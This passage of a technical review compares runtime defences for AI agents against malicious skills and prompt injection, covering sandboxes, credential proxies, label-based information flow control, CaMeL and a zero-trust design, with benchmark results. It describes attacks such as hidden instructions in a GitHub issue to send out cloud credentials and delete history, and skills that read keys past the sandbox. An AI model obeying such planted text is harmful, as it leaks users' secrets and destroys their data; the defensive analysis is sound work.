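| Does the sandbox run? | No | `sandbox.enabled` |
| What happens if it cannot start? | Commands run without it | `failIfUnavailable` |
| Can the agent retry a failed command outside it? | Yes, subject to approval | `allowUnsandboxedCommands: false` |
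| Where can commands write? | The working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added | `denyWrite` for particular paths |
| What can commands read? | Most of the computer, as documented in October 2025 | `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` |

Some legitimate tools do not work in a sandbox, so after a failure the model can ask to run the same command without restrictions. Anthropic notes that a user's rule allowing a command also approves its unsandboxed retry, with no prompt. A user who has allowed all Python commands could therefore lose the sandbox's protection as soon as it blocks `summarise.py`. A skill's own `allowed-tools` line might have the same effect, which is worth testing because an attacker may have written that line.

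Before version 2.1.285, a project's settings could turn the retry back on even if the user had turned it off in their own settings, so a downloaded repository could weaken the user's chosen protection. Claude Code also has no sandbox on native Windows, where it runs commands without one unless the user has required one.

The sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude Code's own file and web tools, local MCP servers and hooks run outside it. An attacker could therefore write instructions for the theft in the text of SKILL.md and have the agent read the key with its file tool. A sandbox rule that blocks access to the key does not apply to that tool, so only the ordinary permission rules could stop the read. The key would also enter the model's context and reach the company that runs the model.

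Running the whole agent inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime closes this gap. A virtual machine gives the strongest separation because it has its own operating-system kernel. The sandbox runtime is still a research preview. On Linux, it builds its list of protected paths only at launch, so it protects some sensitive files in the project's main folder but not copies in repositories that the agent creates later. Anthropic warns that a session with write access to Claude Code's configuration could add a hook or an MCP server that runs without restrictions at the next launch.

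OpenClaw likewise leaves sandboxing to configuration. In either product, installing the agent does not by itself show that its skills run inside a sandbox.

### Keeping credentials elsewhere

A script cannot steal a password that is not on the machine where it runs. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, the agent works in a virtual machine, while a proxy outside it holds the user's GitHub token and issues a more limited credential for the repository. A hostile script could still misuse that credential, for example to change the repository if the credential permits it, but it could not take the original token and use it elsewhere.

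Claude Code's `credentials` setting lists files and environment variables to protect on the user's machine. In its `deny` mode, sandboxed commands cannot read the listed files, and Claude Code removes the listed variables before a command runs. Any key the user forgets to list remains available.

Chen and colleagues describe an attack that these measures might only partly prevent. A developer asks OpenClaw to summarise GitHub issues, and one issue contains hidden instructions to send a file of Amazon cloud credentials to an outside address and delete the project's version history. If the credentials were kept elsewhere, the agent would have none to send, and a network allowlist would block the address. But the agent needs to write to the project folder to do its job, so it might still delete the history. In the logs, the attack would appear as a series of ordinary tool calls.

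### Labels for secrecy and trust

A sandbox controls which files a program may open and which computers it may contact, but not which data goes to which recipient. *Information flow control* labels each piece of data and keeps the label attached as programs use the data. Badhe and Tiwari list an attack in which a skill transforms secret data before sending it, so that a monitor will not recognise it. The label stays attached through such a transformation.

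Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, use two marks, S for secret and U for untrusted. A label can contain either mark, both or neither. Combined data gets every mark of its parts:

{S} ∪ {U} = {S, U}

An email that an agent writes from a private spreadsheet and a stranger's web page is labelled both secret (S) and untrusted (U). A tool checks these labels before a sensitive action. A payment tool might reject anything marked U, and a tool that posts to a public website might reject anything marked S.

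Labels also have to cover decisions based on secret data. If a program sends the message "rich" only when an account balance exceeds some threshold, the message contains no digits from the balance but still reveals something about it. The system therefore treats everything the program does after testing a secret as dependent on that secret.

Tracking data through a language model is harder because nobody can reliably tell which part of its context influenced a reply. Garby and colleagues give each conversation one label that combines the marks of all its messages, and they apply that label to every reply. Once the agent has read one untrusted page, all its later replies in that conversation are marked untrusted.

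### Noninterference

The property that these labels are meant to guarantee is *noninterference*. For secrecy, it means that changing only the secret inputs cannot change what a public observer sees. For trust, it means that changing only the untrusted inputs cannot change the trusted results. In symbols, for a program P, inputs x and y, and an observer n,

x ~ₙ y ⟹ P(x) ~ₙ P(y)

The symbol ~ₙ means "looks the same to observer n". If x and y differ only in the user's SSH key, an observer who sees only public data must see the same thing in both runs.

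A model's replies vary by chance, so the guarantee has to compare probabilities instead of single results. An observer may also learn something from whether a program finishes. Garby and colleagues permit this leak, as most work on information flow does. They require the two sets of probabilities to be *compatible*, meaning that there is a third set, totalling at most 1, that is at least as high as both for every visible result.

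Suppose a program prints "done" with probability 0.6 under one key and otherwise never finishes. If it prints "done" with probability 0.9 under another key, the two behaviours are compatible, because a probability of 0.9 for "done" covers both. If it instead prints "failed" with probability 0.9 under the second key, covering both behaviours would take a total probability of 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5, which exceeds 1, so the program would violate the rule.

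For programs that always finish, compatible probabilities must be identical. The guarantee is weaker for programs that often fail to finish, and a run blocked by a label check counts as unfinished. Suppose a program printed "done" half the time with one key, printed "failed" half the time with another, and otherwise never finished. It would satisfy the rule, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, although either message would reveal which key it had. Garby and colleagues prove that the difference between the two sets of probabilities is at most the average chance of not finishing, which is 0.5 here.

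### The LLMbda calculus

LLMbda is a small programming language for writing agents. It extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language made of functions, with operations for talking to a model and for handling labels. The `fork` operation makes a temporary copy of the conversation, and `clear` empties the current one. An agent can use them to sort an email from a stranger without marking its main conversation as untrusted:

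1. The agent forks the conversation and clears the copy.
2. In the copy, it asks the model to choose a category for the email from a fixed list. The answer is marked U.
3. It discards the copy and keeps only the answer.
4. It checks that the answer is on the list and uses an operation called `endorse` to remove the U mark.
5. It sends a reply with the category as the subject. The email tool accepts the subject because it is now trusted.

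A hostile email can influence at most two bits of the reply, because there are only four categories and log₂ 4 = 2. It can cause the email to be put in the wrong category, but it cannot write the subject line. Without step 4, the email tool would block the reply.

Garby and colleagues proved noninterference for every LLMbda program that does not use `endorse`, including agents that run code written by a model. They checked the proof with Lean, a program for verifying mathematics. In the proof, they build a second version of the program that skips any computation on data the observer cannot see. This version behaves identically for both inputs and finishes at least as often as the original, so it provides the covering probabilities that the definition requires. They also proved that endorsing untrusted data cannot make secret data public.

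The theorems assume that labels are correct, that developers put checks in front of every sensitive tool, and that all data sources are part of the program. The tested agent's bank account and files were simulations written in LLMbda. Garby and colleagues leave modelling real outside tools to later work.

### CaMeL and the price of enforcement

CaMeL, by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, is an earlier system that combines labels with a fixed plan. A privileged model writes a program to carry out the user's request. A second, quarantined model reads untrusted text and can return values to the program but cannot call tools. CaMeL's interpreter runs the program, tracks labels and checks a policy before each tool call. A hostile web page can therefore supply a wrong value but cannot normally add a step to the plan.

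Garby and colleagues compared CaMeL with their own LLMbda agent, Randori, on the 16 user tasks and 9 attacks in the banking part of the AgentDojo benchmark. They ran every combination of task and attack three times, though some CaMeL runs did not complete.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policy checks off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
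| CaMeL, policy checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori without `endorse` | MiMo-v2.5 | 26 of 48 | 0 of 432 |

CaMeL's fixed plan prevented most of the attacks. With policy checks off, only 5 of 622 attacks succeeded (0.8%). In about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool or file that the plan for the user's task would never use. The policy checks stopped the remaining five attacks but nearly halved the number of completed tasks. A high score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how well the checks work. They may still be useful, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed and an attacker who knew the plan might find better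 ones.

Randori's advantage over CaMeL with policy checks is partly due to looser rules, since it enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and allows its planner to endorse untrusted data. Garby and colleagues report that Randori matches CaMeL without policy checks "within confidence intervals", but with 16 distinct tasks those intervals extend about 20 percentage points in each direction, so a ten-point difference could easily go unnoticed.

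Like CaMeL, TypeGuard completes fewer tasks with its defence in place. This similar system, written in Haskell, went from 15 of 21 tasks to 8 when its developers turned on its policies in another part of AgentDojo. Some tasks need untrusted data to influence a sensitive action, such as when a user asks the agent to pay a bill using the details in a file.

CaMeL also has no proof comparable to LLMbda's, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in its tracking. In one, a program changes a variable only if a secret test has a certain outcome. CaMeL raises the variable's label only when the change happens, so an unchanged variable stays public and reveals the secret. In another, CaMeL reruns a failed plan from outside the part that tracks labels. Whether the policy blocks a run can reveal one bit, so about 14 runs could reveal a four-digit PIN. An untrusted value could also become trusted when inserted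 into a longer piece of text.

An attacker can exploit the first two gaps only if CaMeL's plan is written in a way that allows it. A hostile web page normally can't influence the plan, but a skill's author would have a better chance because the agent loads the skill to learn how to do the task.

### Why a skill fits neither label

SKILL.md is hard to label as trusted or untrusted because it has to influence the agent. If the agent marks the file as untrusted, every reply after loading it is also untrusted, and tools that require trusted input won't run. The skill can still explain something to the user but can't send an email or make a payment. If the agent marks the file as trusted, those tools will also accept input shaped by a malicious author's instructions.

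In the AgentDojo tests, both successful attacks on Randori used a task in which the agent had to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without `endorse`, Randori blocked the attack. In another task, the user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. With policy checks off, CaMeL's planner wrote a loop that could run any tool the file named, so the attacker could choose the actions despite the fixed plan. An agent that follows a skill's prose step by step works in much the same way.

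Secrecy labels still help when a skill is trusted. SkillFortify's permissions let the hypothetical skill `sheet-upload` send an SSH key anywhere, but a label can specify who may receive each item. In Garby and colleagues' banking examples, an account number serves as such a label. If the spreadsheet's label allows the accounting service to receive it and the key's label allows nobody, a trusted skill cannot send the key out through a tool that checks labels.

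LLMbda tracks data only through programs written in LLMbda, so it can't track data through the skill's own Python script. A developer could run the script in a sandbox with access to one spreadsheet and no network, and then give its output both the spreadsheet's label and the skill's. The labels would be reliable only if the sandbox enforced those limits.

Running a skill in a separate context partly reduces the need to trust it. The agent could load `sheet-summary` in a forked conversation, read the spreadsheet there, and return only the row count and column names to the main conversation. A hostile instruction in the skill could make the summary wrong but could not direct later actions. This suits skills that return information, but not those meant to edit files or send messages, because the forked conversation would need the tools that the attacker wants to use.

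A fixed plan protects a benign skill from outside text. The planner could read SKILL.md and the user's request and write the whole program before the agent opens a supplier's web page, so the page could not add a step. A malicious skill author could still add one, because the planner follows the skill. However, a person or another program could inspect the plan's code before it ran, and Garby and colleagues suggest automatic analysis of plans as future work. Some skills would be hard to plan in advance because their later steps depend on judgements about what the agent finds along the way.

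Developers could also use more than one level of trust, because LLMbda accepts richer sets of labels. Each skill could have its own label, and each tool could list the skills that may influence it. The file reader might accept `sheet-summary` while the email tool accepts only the user and a mail skill. Every loaded skill would then remove permissions, rather than add them as in SkillGuard's shared policy, because each tool would have to accept all the labels in the conversation. The agent would therefore need separate conversations to remain useful. Garby and colleagues did not test skills, so the effect on how many tasks the agent completes is unknown.

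None of this would stop the word-replacing attack that got past SkillGuard, since a document-editing skill has to be allowed to influence the document. Labels can protect better against theft by a malicious skill than against sabotage.

### Rules from a hazard analysis

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) derive rules about which data flows to forbid from System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method engineers use to find hazards in aircraft and self-driving cars. In their example, a calendar agent that resolves scheduling conflicts discloses a user's health information without any attacker being involved. The user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and the agent moves a work meeting to make room and mentions the appointment in its email to colleagues.

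The analysis begins with the people affected and what they value. The user values privacy and colleagues value prompt notice, so the possible losses are a leak of private information and a late notification. The analyst then identifies behaviour that would cause each loss and writes rules that software can check:

- An event's details are private to people not attending it, and no email may contain information that is private to its recipient.
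- After changing an event, the agent must notify everyone attending it.

The privacy rule withholds the appointment's title from the colleagues because they are not attending, so no model has to recognise that the appointment is medical. However, if the model writing the email has the whole calendar in its context, strict labelling makes every email private, even a harmless one about the new time. Doshi and colleagues suggest hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes, which serves much the same purpose as clearing the conversation in LLMbda.

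Doshi and colleagues use four types of rule. A *blocklist* rule forbids a flow, a *mustlist* rule requires one, an *allowlist* rule permits one without asking, and a *confirmation* rule refers it to the user. Rules of different types can conflict. As a cautious option, Doshi and colleagues suggest forbidding all email after the agent has listed the calendar's events. But if the agent lists the events to find a conflict and then moves a meeting, the mustlist rule requires an email that the blocklist rule forbids.

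The checks need labels for what each tool can do, how confidential its data is and how far to trust its output. Doshi and colleagues propose that MCP servers supply these labels. A company can trust the labels on its own tools, but a malicious server's author could supply false ones. Doshi and colleagues therefore suggest approved vendors or certification for open marketplaces.

Doshi and colleagues tested the rules on a model of the calendar agent in Alloy, a tool that searches for counterexamples. When the model had no rules, Alloy quickly found a case where private data leaked into an email. When the rules were added, it found no violations, and some useful sequences of actions were still possible. Alloy searched only sequences up to a fixed length, and the test did not involve a working agent. They plan to build the software that would enforce the rules.

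This method is useful for skills because its rules come from what the user could lose rather than from the skill author's manifest. A user of `sheet-summary` could require that spreadsheet contents never leave the machine, whatever the skill declares. But Doshi and colleagues limit the method to agents built for one task because the hazards of a general-purpose agent are hard to specify, and people install skills mostly to give general-purpose agents more tasks.

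### A zero-trust runtime

Yang and colleagues combine several of these ideas in a *zero-trust* architecture, which treats outside content as untrusted and checks each use of it. It has three parts:

- A registry verifies the identity of tool providers cryptographically, so that an agent cannot install a package merely because its name seems plausible.
- The runtime marks outside content as tainted and follows it through the model's reasoning. If tainted reasoning leads to an email or a change in a code repository, the runtime blocks the action until someone approves it or a cleaning step removes the taint.
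- A separate supervisor model examines each proposed tool call, its arguments and the origin of the prompt before the call takes effect.

Yang and colleagues propose this architecture but report no implementation or experiment, and each part leaves a difficult question open. A registry can prove that a tool comes from a particular provider, but not that it is the right tool for the user's request. Yang and colleagues recognise that a model can lose a tag by paraphrasing the tagged text, and propose a tamper-proof record of where data came from. Such a record shows what the model read but not which passage influenced its reply. LLMbda marks the whole reply, so it doesn't need to identify the passage, but it blocks more actions as a result.

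Yang and colleagues object that existing model-based guards have to read the same hostile text as the agent and can be manipulated by it too. Their own supervisor is open to the same objection. A supervisor that saw only the user's request, the tool's name and the labels would be harder to manipulate, but it could miss a harmful argument in the tool call.

SKILL.md is as hard to label here as in LLMbda, since a malicious author can have a valid identity in the registry.

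### The runtime defences compared

The table gives measured costs where a study reports them. The task counts for CaMeL and Randori come from the same banking test.

| Defence | What it blocks | What it must trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillGuard | Tool calls outside the session's permissions | Manifests and a model's reading of scripts | 24.7% more tokens on average |
| Progent | Tool calls and arguments outside the task's policy | The model that writes the policy and whoever approves changes | May block tasks that need a new tool |
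| AgentBound | An MCP server's use of unlisted files and addresses | The container and the user's settings | 0.6 milliseconds on average |
| Shell sandbox | A script's writes outside permitted folders and its unapproved connections | The operating system, the allowlist and whoever approves exceptions | Some tools fail or need exceptions |
| Container or virtual machine around the agent | The same actions, including those of file tools, MCP servers and hooks | The isolation software and the choice of files and addresses inside | Set-up and maintenance |
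| Credential proxy | Theft of the original credential | The proxy and the limits on the credential it issues | A proxy to run and permissions to define |
| CaMeL with policy checks | New steps from untrusted text and forbidden data flows | The planner, the labels and an unproven interpreter | Completed tasks fell from 32–34 of 48 to 18 |
| LLMbda, as used in Randori | Data flows that break the label rules | The labels, the checks on tools and the planner's endorsements | 31–36 of 48 tasks completed; tools rewritten in a new language |
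| Hazard-derived rules | Flows and sequences that the analysis identified | The analysis and the labels on tools | A separate analysis for each agent; no working enforcement yet |
| Zero-trust runtime | Unverified tools and sensitive actions based on tainted text, if built | The registry, the taint tracking and the supervisor model | Unknown |
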